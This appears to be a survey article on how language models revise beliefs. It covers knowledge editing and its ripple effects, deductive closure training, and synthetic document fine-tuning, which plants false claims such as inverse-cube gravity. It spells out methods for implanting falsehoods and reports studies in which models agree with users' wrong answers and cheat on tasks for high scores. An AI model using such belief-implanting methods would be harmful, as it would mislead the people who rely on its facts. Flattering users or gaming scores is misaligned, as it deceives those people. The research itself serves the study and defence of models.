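Putting the fact in the prompt works better because the model can combine it with its existing knowledge while answering, but this is closer to pretending than to believing. Logical generalisation remained weak even with the fact in the prompt. GPT-3 declined to answer 49 of 100 sampled questions of this type.

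Cohen and colleagues also looked at 200 wrong answers from each of three models edited with ROME. Depending on the model, 20.5% to 27% of these were the model's original answer, 31% to 45% were something like "unknown", and the rest were other wrong or irrelevant answers. These figures understate how often a model kept its original answer when the edit implied a new one, if the sample included tests such as relation specificity, where the original answer is correct and can't count as an error. Still, an edit often removes a true belief without replacing it with the implied false one. For example, a model might stop saying that the Colosseum is in Italy and say instead that its location is unknown.

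### Changes spread to facts stored nearby

In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute the pattern to where a model stores its facts. For each fact, they calculate a gradient, which lists how much a small increase in each weight would raise the probability of the answer. Their measure, GradSim, is the cosine similarity between the gradients of two facts.

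If a small training step follows the gradient of one fact, the probability of another changes by roughly the size of the step times the dot product of the two gradients. Making one fact more probable therefore does the same for facts with similar gradients and doesn't affect those with perpendicular gradients.

On RippleEdits, GradSim correlated at up to 0.85 with how well an edit carried over to the facts that should change, but it did not correlate significantly with changes to facts that should stay the same. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown causation. Their data also form two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, so the correlation may partly reflect whether an edit worked.

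They describe three kinds of failure after an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria:

- Negation: the model completes "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria".
- Over-rippling: the model answers "Syria" to related questions, such as which language he speaks.
- Language: a model that learned a fact in English may not know it in Chinese, or the reverse.

The paper's abstract links all three to low gradient similarity. Negation, however, failed because the similarity between a claim and its denial was very high. The two sentences share nearly all their words and presumably much of their storage, so training on one also strengthens the other.

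Liu and colleagues tested nine editing methods on negation. In one example, the model should learn that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English. On three of four datasets, an edited Llama-3-8B gave the new answer 52% to 89% of the time when the sentence contained "is not". On the fourth, it did so only 4% to 8% of the time, although Liu and colleagues write that all the methods collapse on all four datasets.

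After an edit saying that her mother tongue is *not* English, models still tended to answer that it is, at rates between 34% and 92% across methods and datasets. In *Negation Neglect*, by contrast, documents saying that Ed Sheeran "did not win" produced almost no belief that he had won. That experiment covered only two claims, but it suggests that the tendency to ignore negation is worse for narrow edits than for ordinary fine-tuning.

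Even without negation, an edited model's answers depend heavily on the form of the question. After MEMIT edits, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 93.4% of direct prompts from one dataset, but it labeled only 37.3% of the same statements as true.

A model's answers about facts that have no logical connection to the edit can also change. In one example from Baser and colleagues, an edit about politics changes an answer about music. They compared the hidden states of pairs of facts at a single middle layer before any editing, then edited one fact and measured how much the model's output for the other shifted. Across three models and five editing methods, similarity between the hidden states had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.92 with the size of the shift, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. They chose the 1,000 pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, which probably raises both sets of figures.

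Related topics, however, are often stored close together. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model instead of replacing it. All eight methods they tested for removing knowledge of hazardous biology reduced accuracy most on topics close to the target and less on distant ones. The researchers point out that a model can lose two concepts together because they often appear in the same texts, even if neither implies the other. For the same reason, an edit about Rome could change a model's beliefs about Milan as easily as its beliefs about the Colosseum.

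### Newer methods and reasoning models

Later editing methods haven't solved the problem. *SUIT* (2025) reports a test of 100 edits about popular subjects in which AlphaEdit got every alias question right, but only 21% of logical generalisation questions and 48% of Compositionality I questions. AlphaEdit and the other two methods in the comparison all scored zero on Compositionality II, the question type in the Colosseum example.

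Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured both sides of the ripple effect in GPT-J. Averaged over five methods, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did so, while 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. Such averages depend heavily on the mix of easy and hard questions, so the 62.5% may be less encouraging than it looks next to the other results. The damage was greater when the keys of the facts to preserve were close to the edited fact's key or densely packed together. Huang and colleagues' own method plans the changes to related facts jointly, refuses edits that look too risky, and improves both kinds of score by at least 7%.

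Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often abandon the edit, even though writing "the Colosseum is in Rome" puts the edited name into the text and might be expected to help. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, edited Qwen3-32B with AlphaEdit. The model recalled 97.6% of a set of counterfactual edits when it answered immediately, but only 35.5% when it reasoned first. For more realistic updates, such as a company's new chief executive, recall fell from 96.5% to 17.5%.

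Whether an edited fact survives reasoning depends heavily on how the model learned it. After ordinary fine-tuning on paraphrased questions, the same model still recalled 99.3% of the counterfactual edits when it reasoned. Edits made by other kinds of training were less robust. One model, trained only on final answers, first recalled the new claim that Harry Kendall Thaw had married Vishal Bhardwaj, then labeled it "fictional" and reverted to its earlier knowledge.

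In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) found similar reversals in a reasoning version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. After a single edit, none of the methods that change or add weights got more than 18% of the follow-on questions right, while a method that retrieves the new fact as text got 42%. In some cases the edited model invented a plausible explanation to keep its reasoning coherent. This resembles giving up an auxiliary belief to save a claim, but nobody counted how often it happens.

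Step-by-step reasoning therefore applies mild consistency pressure, but this often works against the falsehood. The model recalls other facts, detects the conflict and drops the new claim. *CRANE* (2026) describes something similar in reasoning models that also process images, which argue about contradictions that simpler models passively accept. In belief revision terms, a narrow edit is often too weakly entrenched to survive a conflict with older beliefs.

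A model can also return to its old belief without lengthy reasoning. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) gives an example in which a model has learned that someone else is now the US president. Putting the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the main question brings back the old answer.

Hase and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for such failures. The editing method may be bad, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or the edit may change only one of the many speakers that the model simulates. The experiments on ordinary models can't easily separate these explanations. They also cover only open models, because editing requires access to the weights, and none of those models has more than 70 billion parameters.

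### A comparison with an exact reasoner

The right conclusion from new evidence also depends on what the model believed before. Hase and colleagues could control those earlier beliefs when they compared their language model with a Bayesian reasoner, because they had chosen all of the model's training data.

The training text was 204 million tokens of simple, generated sentences about people and things in Wikidata, covering 100,000 facts. Some properties depended on others. For instance, where someone studied affected their likely occupation, and where they were born affected their likely citizenship. The sentences contained random errors. A small model with 83 million parameters trained on this text until it had memorised more than 90% of the facts.

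The Bayesian reasoner learns by counting the same sentences. For a basic property such as someone's school, it uses

P(school) = (1 + sentences naming that school) / (number of possible schools + all sentences about this person's school)

To predict the person's occupation, it considers every school they might have attended and weights each by its probability. An edit counts as extra sentences, up to 1,000 in one version.

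Suppose there are ten possible schools and 20 sentences that all say Arthur Green went to school A. The reasoner gives A a probability of 21/30, or 0.70. An edit equivalent to 1,000 sentences saying he went to school B then raises the probability of B from 0.03 to 0.97. If 80% of people from B are politicians, compared with 5% from every other school, the probability that he is a politician should rise from 0.075 to 0.78.

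Hase and colleagues created 5,000 test cases and edited the language model by fine-tuning a small number of additional weights. These are the results for edits that should have changed the answer to a dependent question, such as the person's occupation:

| Question | Agreement with the reasoner before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The dependent fact about the same person | 97% | 1% |
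| The edited property, for someone else | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent property, for someone else | 98% | 98% |

The model learned every edit but almost never drew the conclusion that followed from it. Its average error in the probability of the dependent fact rose from 0.34 to 0.59. One edit changed a woman's university, which made it likely that she was a politician, but the model didn't infer this. Its beliefs about other people barely changed.

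The model also became less consistent in how it treated a sentence and the same sentence followed by "is true". On negations and on sentences joined by "and" or "or", it broke the rules of probability about as much as before the edit. We can learn little about editing from that, since the model had apparently never learned what these words mean. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better on all these tests, and they tried only one editing method. But the model had seen plenty of evidence that schools and occupations go together, and there was a definite right answer, so neither missing evidence nor ambiguity explains its failure.

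### Why an edit is not a revision

AGM describes a believer who accepts a new claim and then restores consistency. Knowledge editing does only the first step, and only for some ways of asking. The Success postulate holds when the question resembles the training prompt, but it often fails when the model has to judge whether the statement is true or reason before answering. That also violates Extensionality, which requires logically equivalent claims to have the same effect. Closure fails because the model doesn't adopt the facts that the edit implies, and Inclusion fails because the model makes new errors that don't follow from anything it believed.

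The edited model is better described as a belief base to which someone has added a sentence without resolving the conflicts. It answers that Rome is in France but often still answers that the Colosseum is in Italy, so to that extent the falsehood stays isolated. Some true beliefs are lost anyway, but how entrenched they were doesn't seem to determine which ones. Their closeness to the edited fact in the model's internal representations is a better predictor. Under Parikh's relevance condition, which protects beliefs that share no vocabulary with the new claim, a political edit would not be allowed to change an answer about music.

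None of these experiments measured how firmly the model held each related belief beforehand, so they can't show whether entrenchment would predict which beliefs the model gave up if it did revise them. A developer who wants the model to adopt an edit's consequences has to train for them. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts. Gao and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-32B on questions that require the new fact as an intermediate step, and on the reasoning that leads to the answer. When the model reasoned, its accuracy on multi-step questions about counterfactual edits reached 83%, compared with 14% after AlphaEdit.

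## Training on a claim's consequences: deductive closure training

A model edited to place Rome in France often still places the Colosseum in Italy, because the edit doesn't train it on what follows from the new claim. Deductive closure training (DCT) adds that training. The model generates statements that follow from a claim or contradict it, a selection step decides which of them to treat as true, and the developer fine-tunes the model on those. *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek et al., 2024) introduced the method to make models more accurate and easier to update. But like majority-vote training, DCT can take its labels from the model's own confidence, so a falsehood that the model holds firmly enough can cause DCT to label related truths as false and train the model accordingly.

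### Repairing answers with a constraint solver

DCT builds on earlier systems that leave the model's parameters unchanged and correct its answers afterwards. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, asked a model yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, such as whether a poodle is a dog, and stored each answer with the model's confidence as its weight. They also collected 2,612 weighted constraints, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". A weighted MaxSAT solver then looked for the set of answers that minimized the total weight of broken constraints and changed answers.

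For example, the model classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate. Dropping "plant" would have contradicted several other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver dropped "vertebrate". The solver raised the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed truths and accepted falsehoods) from 69.3 to 85.8. The model's mistakes were probably unusually easy to fix. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but also oddities such as "a poodle is a bathroom", which conflict with nearly all its other answers about poodles, whereas a popular falsehood usually has more support.

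The solver also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but it also answered that rats catch mice and have tails. Many weak constraints connect those properties with being a cat, and together they outweighed the correct answer. If that answer had a weight of 0.9 and five constraints of weight 0.2 opposed it, the penalty would be 1.0 for keeping it and only 0.9 for changing it.

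ConCoRD uses a second model to estimate whether one answer implies or contradicts another, so it doesn't need hand-collected constraints. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) report in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* that it corrected 723 of a model's wrong answers to the BeliefBank questions and made 277 correct ones wrong. In one case from a separate test on images, ConCoRD changed a correct answer to agree with a wrong one that the model strongly believed.

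*Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) went further with a system called REFLEX. It asks the model why each possible answer might be true, then why those reasons might be true, and so on, until it has a network of about 350 statements per question. On three sets of science questions, a solver raised the share of applicable rules satisfied by the model's beliefs from 86–88% to 96–97%. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 79.4% to 79.9% on one set, from 74.0% to 75.0% on another, and from 80.2% to 80.0% on the third.

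In one of REFLEX's failures, two false beliefs overturned a correct one. The model correctly judged it false that river deltas can always provide fresh water, but it strongly believed that a river delta is a kind of reservoir and that a reservoir can always provide fresh water. Together, these two beliefs imply that deltas can always provide fresh water, so the solver changed the correct answer to match. In a sample of 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong, about 30% involved incorrect beliefs that the solver had failed to correct.

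### From repairing answers to training on them

DCT uses the same kind of reasoning to produce training data:

1. Choose a seed claim. It can come from the model itself, from a trusted source, or from a developer who wants to change what the model believes.
2. Prompt the model to write statements that the seed implies and statements that contradict it. An optional second prompt asks the model to check each of these relations, and a program discards the doubtful ones.
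3. Score each statement, including the seed, by asking the model to label it and comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false".
4. Find the most probable consistent way of marking the statements true or false. If the seed is true, its implications must be true and its contradictions false. If the seed is false, each of the others can be either.
5. Fine-tune the model on the statements marked true. For fact-checking tasks, the training also includes examples that label the rejected statements false.

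The method relies on models being better at judging how statements relate to each other than at judging whether each one is true. For example, a model may be unable to say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died, but able to work it out when the prompt gives his birth and death dates.

The consistency check compares the seed with one other statement at a time, so it can miss conflicts like the one in the discursive dilemma, where three statements about the Great Wall clash only when taken together. DCT could mark all three as true and train the model on a contradiction. REFLEX can represent such a conflict because its rules can have several premises.

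### When a popular falsehood wins the selection

Suppose the seed is the Great Wall claim, and the model gives it a probability of 0.90. The model also writes three true statements that contradict it:

- No wall on Earth is visible from the Moon with the naked eye (0.7).
- The astronauts were right to deny that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon (0.7).
- The Great Wall is too narrow to see from the Moon (0.6).

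The selection formula multiplies the probabilities of the chosen labels, as if the statements were independent. If the seed is true, all three of the others must be false:

0.90 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.0324

If the seed is false, the best choice is to mark the others true:

0.10 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.0294

The falsehood narrowly wins, so DCT marks all three truths false, although the model considered each of them more likely true than not. Small changes reverse the result:

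| Situation | Product if the falsehood is kept | Product if it is rejected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood at 0.90, three truths | 0.0324 | 0.0294 | Kept |
| Falsehood at 0.85, three truths | 0.0306 | 0.0441 | Rejected |
| Falsehood at 0.90, plus a fourth truth at 0.6 | 0.0130 | 0.0176 | Rejected |
| Trainer fixes the falsehood as true | Not needed | Not allowed | Kept |

The falsehood wins if its odds of being true are greater than the product of the three truths' odds. Its probability of 0.90 gives it odds of 9 to 1, and the truths' odds multiply to about 8.2 to 1, so it wins. Adding a fourth truth with a probability of 0.6 raises the product to 12.25 to 1, and the falsehood loses.

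An entrenchment ranking never adds levels together, so it would keep the falsehood in every row of the table. DCT lets weakly held truths combine, which should help against a myth that conflicts with many facts. But BeliefBank also added up weak evidence, and this led it to classify a rat as a cat.

The truths may not be independent, either. Suppose the fourth is "even on a cloudless day, nobody could see the Great Wall from the Moon". This adds very little to the other three, but the formula counts it as independent evidence, which changes the result. Whether the myth survives could depend on how many ways of denying it the model happens to write.

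If the model already believes an implication, the same probability appears in both products and cancels out, but if the model disbelieves it, the implication counts against the seed. Extra statements therefore never help the seed in this step, so a believable supporting story doesn't help a falsehood.

True seeds face the same risk. Suppose the model gives "the Great Wall is in China" a probability of 0.90, but mistakenly lists "the Great Wall is in Asia" as a contradiction and gives it 0.95. Keeping the seed scores 0.045 and rejecting it scores 0.095, so DCT marks a true claim false. Akyürek and colleagues examined 100 implications and contradictions that the model had written and found that only 74 were what the prompt asked for. The optional check kept 33 of the 100, and 27 of those were valid.

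These scores don't matter if the trainer fixes the seed as true, as Akyürek and colleagues do for trusted sources and for edits. DCT then discards anything inconsistent with the seed, even a hundred true statements to which the model assigns a probability of 0.99 each. Fixing the seed this way applies AGM's Success postulate to training.

### More accuracy, and more denial

Akyürek and colleagues ran all their experiments on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. In their main test of accuracy, they had the model judge claims from CREAK, a dataset of true and false claims about people, places and things. In the unsupervised version, the model supplied its own seeds, 93 after duplicates were removed. Accuracy rose from 71.7% with ordinary prompting to 83.5%.

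Much of this gain didn't depend on the implications and contradictions. Training only on seeds that the model considered probable gave 80.0% accuracy, and the difference from the full method was not statistically significant. The consistency check seems to matter more, since including implications and contradictions without the check gave 77.5%.

They also tested 250 pairs of similar claims with opposite truth values, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The share of pairs in which the model called both claims true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. That is a real gain in consistency, but part of it came from denying more claims. The paper also reports overall accuracy on these pairs, from which one can calculate the last two rows here:

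| Model's labels for the pair | Ordinary prompting | DCT |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 36.8% | 49.6% |
| Both "true" | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Both "false" | 18.4% | 27.6% |
| Both wrong | 10.4% | 3.6% |

Calling both claims false isn't a contradiction, because Zendaya could have grown up in a third country, but it does mean rejecting a true claim. The version trained with contradictions and no implications made this error most often. Its "both true" pairs fell to 12.0%, while its "both false" pairs rose to 36.8%. A developer who measured only contradictions would prefer that version, although it was slightly less accurate than the full method.

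Training also worked better than reasoning about the answers afterwards. When DCT started from the test claims without their labels and used the optional check, it reached 85.5%. Correcting answers with the same kind of reasoning but no fine-tuning, as in REFLEX, gave 77.7%.

These are averages over all claims. Akyürek and colleagues don't report separate results for claims the model was confidently wrong about at the start, where the worked example suggests training could go badly. An average can rise by 12 points even if the model becomes more confident in some of those false claims.

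### Making a false edit spread

Ordinary fine-tuning often fails to teach even simple consequences of a fact. A model trained on "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" may be unable to name Karen Lawrence's child. On such questions, ordinary fine-tuning scored 2.2% and DCT scored 48.3%, although the researchers hadn't designed their prompt for the task. DCT scored only between 11% and 16% at reversing descriptions, such as going from "the ninth Chancellor of Germany" to Olaf Scholz.

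The same ability also spreads false claims. The MQuAKE benchmark tests whether a model edited with new facts can answer questions that require combining them with other knowledge. Akyürek and colleagues used its counterfactual part, in which the new facts are false. They treated each edit as a seed, fixed it as true and trained the model on its implications, written as questions and answers.

In one version of DCT, the model first listed related facts and then combined them with the edit. In the prompt's example, the claim is that Stephen Hawking was born and raised in Russia. The related facts include that the capital of Russia is Moscow, and one of the conclusions is that the capital of Hawking's home country is Moscow. The table gives the percentage of questions that each method got right according to the benchmark:

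| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.7 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| MEMIT (direct change to the weights) | 11.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| MeLLo (retrieves edits as text) | 15.3 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| DCT, implications only | 20.0 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| DCT, with related facts | 41.7 | 14.2 | 12.3 |
| DCT, both kinds combined | 30.0 | 18.9 | 15.4 |

With ten edits, the best version of DCT scored 41.7%, against 0.7% for plain fine-tuning. The exact figures are uncertain because each run had only 30 test questions, three per edit. But the best version of DCT clearly did better than plain fine-tuning, at least for small numbers of edits.

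A "correct" answer is one that would be true if the edit were true. The edits are false, so the score measures how far each falsehood has spread. If one of the edits had given Hawking a different home country, a model would lose points for answering that the capital of his home country is London. Plain fine-tuning scores poorly as an editing method, but it would also do less damage if someone trained the model on a myth by mistake.

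DCT also trained the model on statements that the edits don't imply. Given the false claim that Chauncey Billups, an American basketball player, is associated with pesäpallo, the model inferred from the sport's popularity in Finland that he was born there, although someone can play a Finnish sport without being Finnish. This goes beyond deductive closure, since the model made up the background that would make the edit least surprising. When the researchers examined statements from the version with related facts, they judged only 36% to be strict logical implications and 69% to be plausible given the edit.

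Like the editing experiments, this one can't test whether entrenchment predicts which true beliefs the model lost, because the benchmark only measures whether the expected new answer appears.

Akyürek and colleagues warn that people could use these techniques to train models towards "(logically consistent) false facts", which would make the models more effective at producing misinformation. They add that DCT may perpetuate hallucinations in some domains without their tests detecting it.

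### Why the accuracy guarantee excludes popular myths

Akyürek and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, a model becomes more accurate by training on its own conclusions. The proof covers a simplified version of DCT that generates one implication per seed, skips the consistency check and trains to convergence on unlimited data.

Let q be a question and a\* its correct answer. During training, the model answers a seed question q₀ and uses that answer when it writes an answer to q. The conditions are:

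- For every seed question that could lead to q, the probability that the model answered the seed correctly is at least p\*.
- On average, seeing a correct seed answer raises the probability of a\* to at least its original value divided by p\*.

By Proposition 1, DCT doesn't reduce the probability of the correct answer to q if both conditions hold. After training, that probability is an average over all the seed answers the model might have given. Ignoring the wrong seed answers can only lower the total. The correct ones make up at least p\* of the cases, and in those cases the average probability of a\* is at least the original value divided by p\*, so the product is at least the original value.

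The first condition fails for a popular falsehood. The argument for it is that the questions a model generates most often are common in its training text, so the model is more likely to answer them correctly. Common questions about myths are an exception, and the paper itself cites TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, as counterevidence.

Suppose q asks whether motorways are visible from the Moon, and the model correctly says no with a probability of 0.6. The seed question is whether the Great Wall is visible. If the model has just answered the seed correctly, it gets the motorway question right with a probability of 0.9, but if it has just repeated the myth, this falls to 0.3. Now compare two models:

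- One answers the Great Wall question correctly 90% of the time. After training, its probability of answering the motorway question correctly is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.
- The other answers the Great Wall question correctly 10% of the time. Its probability becomes 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36.

The same procedure improves one model's answer and worsens the other's. Formally, one could still set p\* to 0.1 for the model that believes the myth. But then a correct seed answer would have to make the correct answer to the motorway question ten times as likely, which would raise its probability from 0.6 to 6, above the maximum of 1.

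If a condition fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but accuracy does not necessarily fall. The proposition leaves out the consistency check, which might still reject the myth if enough contrary facts come up.

### Later work on coherence

More recent research supports using a model's own judgement as a source of training data. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on text it had written and judged factual often improved factuality more than fine-tuning on verified text. The gains carried over across three domains. But this kind of filter also keeps mistakes the model is confident about.

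In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a general theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers by multiplying the probability of each answer given the ones before it, then taking the logarithm. A set is coherent when its answers make each other predictable. They predict that optimising coherence succeeds when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generates correct answers.

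The most coherent set needn't contain the most probable answer to each question. Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with sauces for burgers and fries, and their example also works for the Great Wall. Suppose a model has to say whether the Wall is visible from the Moon and give the main reason. It gives these probabilities to the possible pairs of answers:

| Visible? | Main reason | Probability |
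|---|---|---|
| Yes | The Wall is enormously wide | 0.300 |
| No | The Wall is too narrow | 0.175 |
| No | The Moon is too far away | 0.175 |
| No | The Wall is the colour of the ground | 0.175 |
| No | The air is too hazy | 0.175 |

The model gives "no" a probability of 0.70, but the most coherent pair of answers is that the Wall is visible and enormously wide. Similarly, among the simulated authors, a falsehood benefited when its believers agreed on one explanation.

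Qiu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far accuracy on a sample of N labelled questions can differ from accuracy on all questions. With probability 1 − δ, the difference is at most

√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

where χ is the coherence of the answers, a negative number that is closer to zero for more coherent sets. With 1,000 labelled questions and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 11 percentage points if χ is −10 and 32 points if χ is −100. Coherence therefore makes a test on labelled questions more informative about the rest. But a coherent set of false answers gets the same bound as an equally coherent set of true ones, and only the labels can tell them apart.

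*Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2025) uses labels to target wrong beliefs directly. When a model answers a question incorrectly, the method searches for a statement that the model finds plausible and that makes the wrong answer likely, such as "swallows are fish". It then trains the model to assign less probability to that statement and more to one that supports the correct answer. The largest gains in accuracy on new questions ranged from 7.1 to 9.6 percentage points across three models with about 7 billion parameters.

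Correcting the answers alone was less successful. On one dataset, training the model OLMo on the correct answers fixed 92.6% of the mistakes it had made on the training questions, but its accuracy on new questions fell from 42.9% to 39.6%. This suggests that a developer who wants to remove a myth should train the model to deny it and also look for the beliefs that support it. Unlike unsupervised DCT, however, the method needs someone to know the correct answer first.

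The closest test of what happens when a model starts out wrong concerns the habit of agreeing with users' mistakes. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) first trained open models to have particular faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. These methods make a model's responses agree across samples or across versions of a prompt, whereas DCT compares different statements. To create the habit, they trained models on arithmetic problems in which the user proposes a correct answer and the model confirms it. The models then also tended to confirm incorrect answers.

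Consistency training reduced the models' habit of agreeing with users in only 25% of 174 runs. The method with the largest effect made models confirm wrong answers 18.8 percentage points more often on average. Other faults usually improved, such as cheating on tasks to get a high score, which became less common in 63% of runs. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that vary from one response to the next and amplifies stable ones. The responses that agreed with users followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the cheating took many forms.

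The effect depended heavily on the starting model. Consistency training increased agreement with wrong answers by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models, but the average change was close to zero in versions that had already been through ordinary post-training. Africa and Mani contrast their result with earlier work on ordinary models, where the same methods reinforced good behaviour because the models' initial responses were usually good.

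One of those methods trains the model to give the same answer when a user adds a misleading opinion as it gives to the neutral question. That protects a correct answer from a user's mistakes. But if the model already answers the neutral question by saying that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, the same training would teach it to keep saying so to a user who correctly objects.

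## Cakes at 450°F and inverse-cube gravity: false facts taught through documents

Deductive closure training has the model work out what follows from a false claim, whereas in synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), another model does this beforehand, when it writes the training documents. Wang, Griffin and colleagues developed SDF at Anthropic for safety research and described it in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025). A developer could use it to overwrite a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects with errors, or to convince a model that it has a chance to misbehave and then see whether it does. Wang and colleagues found that the method could implant all but the most implausible claims.

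### From a false world to a trained model

Take the claim that cakes should bake at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C). The method works like this:

1. A researcher supplies a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world where the claim is true. In the cake world, professional bakers also use frozen butter and add vinegar and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.
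2. A language model lists the key facts in the description, then kinds of document that could mention them, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
3. It comes up with ideas for particular documents of each kind and writes them.
4. It criticises and revises each document.
5. The developer fine-tunes the target model on the documents as if they were ordinary pretraining text.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply a model comes to believe what it learns this way. They implanted 24 claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, averaging about 500 tokens, and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages helped stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. Writing the documents cost about $80 per claim.

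The researchers sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility. Two grades depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends.

| Grade | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
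| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The uprising against Syria's Assad regime in December 2024 failed |

The egregious grade is a mix that includes the cake claim and the claims that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places and that the Great Wall of China continues under the Pacific to California. At least one claim in the last grade is true. An attacker did shoot two Minnesota state legislators on 14 June 2025, so the published list may give the true version of that event by mistake.

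Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and direct editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts designed to convince the model of the claim and kept the most effective one. For direct editing, they split each universe context into single-sentence facts and then used AlphaEdit.

### How far the cake claim spread

One set of tests checked whether the models would use a claim that nobody had mentioned to them. There were three kinds of task:

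- Practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or building a web page with a recipe.
- Causal implications, such as the temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery kitchen.
- Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from guessed quantities. As Slocum and colleagues explain in a summary of the paper, a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

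Claude judged whether each answer matched the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers. SDF models used all but the egregious false claims in most practical tasks, and they also used the false claims in indirect reasoning. Prompted models did about as well. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one aspect of a story without the rest.

The published transcripts are about a different claim, that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios. When a user asked whether a master's programme in finance should require psychology courses, the SDF model recommended them. It cited Dr Elena Marconi's 2018 research and a Swiss hedge fund whose predictions had improved by 23%, both from the universe context. The model edited with AlphaEdit discussed the arguments on each side and mentioned none of this.

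Slocum and colleagues also report that false beliefs about gravity affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets (planets orbiting other stars), a question several steps removed from Newton's law. The effects of other kinds of training may not spread as far. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training models on political conversations shifted their opinions, but the shift faded on less closely related questions.

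It's less clear that the SDF models inferred these consequences themselves. The universe contexts included some implications, and a set of 40,000 documents about baking could easily cover kitchen safety or the cost of ovens. When the researchers kept the number of documents fixed but made them more varied, the models did much better on the indirect tests and about the same on direct questions. Variety may help a model generalise, or the more varied documents may just cover more of the test questions already.

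The scoring also favours models that recite the false story. For Fermi estimates, the judge is told to count an answer as false belief only if it contains specific details from the universe context. A model that silently assumed a shorter life for the ovens would probably be scored as ambiguous, even though it had correctly inferred this from the false claim.

### The document writer decides what else changes

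If gravity follows an inverse-cube law, a lot of other physics has to change too. Suppose the Earth moves in a circle of radius r around a Sun of mass M. The Sun's pull has to supply the acceleration v²/r that keeps the Earth on the circle, so

GM/r³ = v²/r

which gives a speed of v = √(GM)/r and a year of

T = 2πr/v = 2πr²/√(GM)

Under the real inverse-square law, the year is 2πr^(3/2)/√(GM). The year would be √r times as long under the false inverse-cube law. If r is 150 billion metres and G keeps its usual value in metric units, that is about 387,000 of our years.

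Someone who believes the false law could avoid this by making G larger, so that the Earth's year comes out right. But under an inverse-cube law, a planet's orbital period grows with the square of its orbit's radius, so Jupiter, which is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth, would take 27 years to go round instead of 12. Orbits would also be unstable, so the slightest disturbance would send a planet into the Sun or off into space, and there might be no exoplanets to find.

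In AGM, the believer's entrenchment ranking would determine which of these beliefs to give up, but in SDF the writer of the universe context can make that choice before training starts. Slocum and colleagues use this example, asking whether the length of the year changes or some mechanism preserves it. If the documents describe such a mechanism, the model can learn it along with the false law and doesn't have to resolve the conflict itself.

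The writer can also change the evidence. Someone who accepted the cake claim would normally have to conclude that professional bakers are wrong about cakes. In the false world, professional bakers recommend 450°F, so the model can keep trusting them. One of the researchers' sample training conversations attributes the advice to a real textbook, Wayne Gisslen's *Professional Baking*. In the gravity story, Newton publishes the inverse-cube law in 1687. The model keeps its auxiliary belief that experts are reliable but loses true beliefs about what they said.

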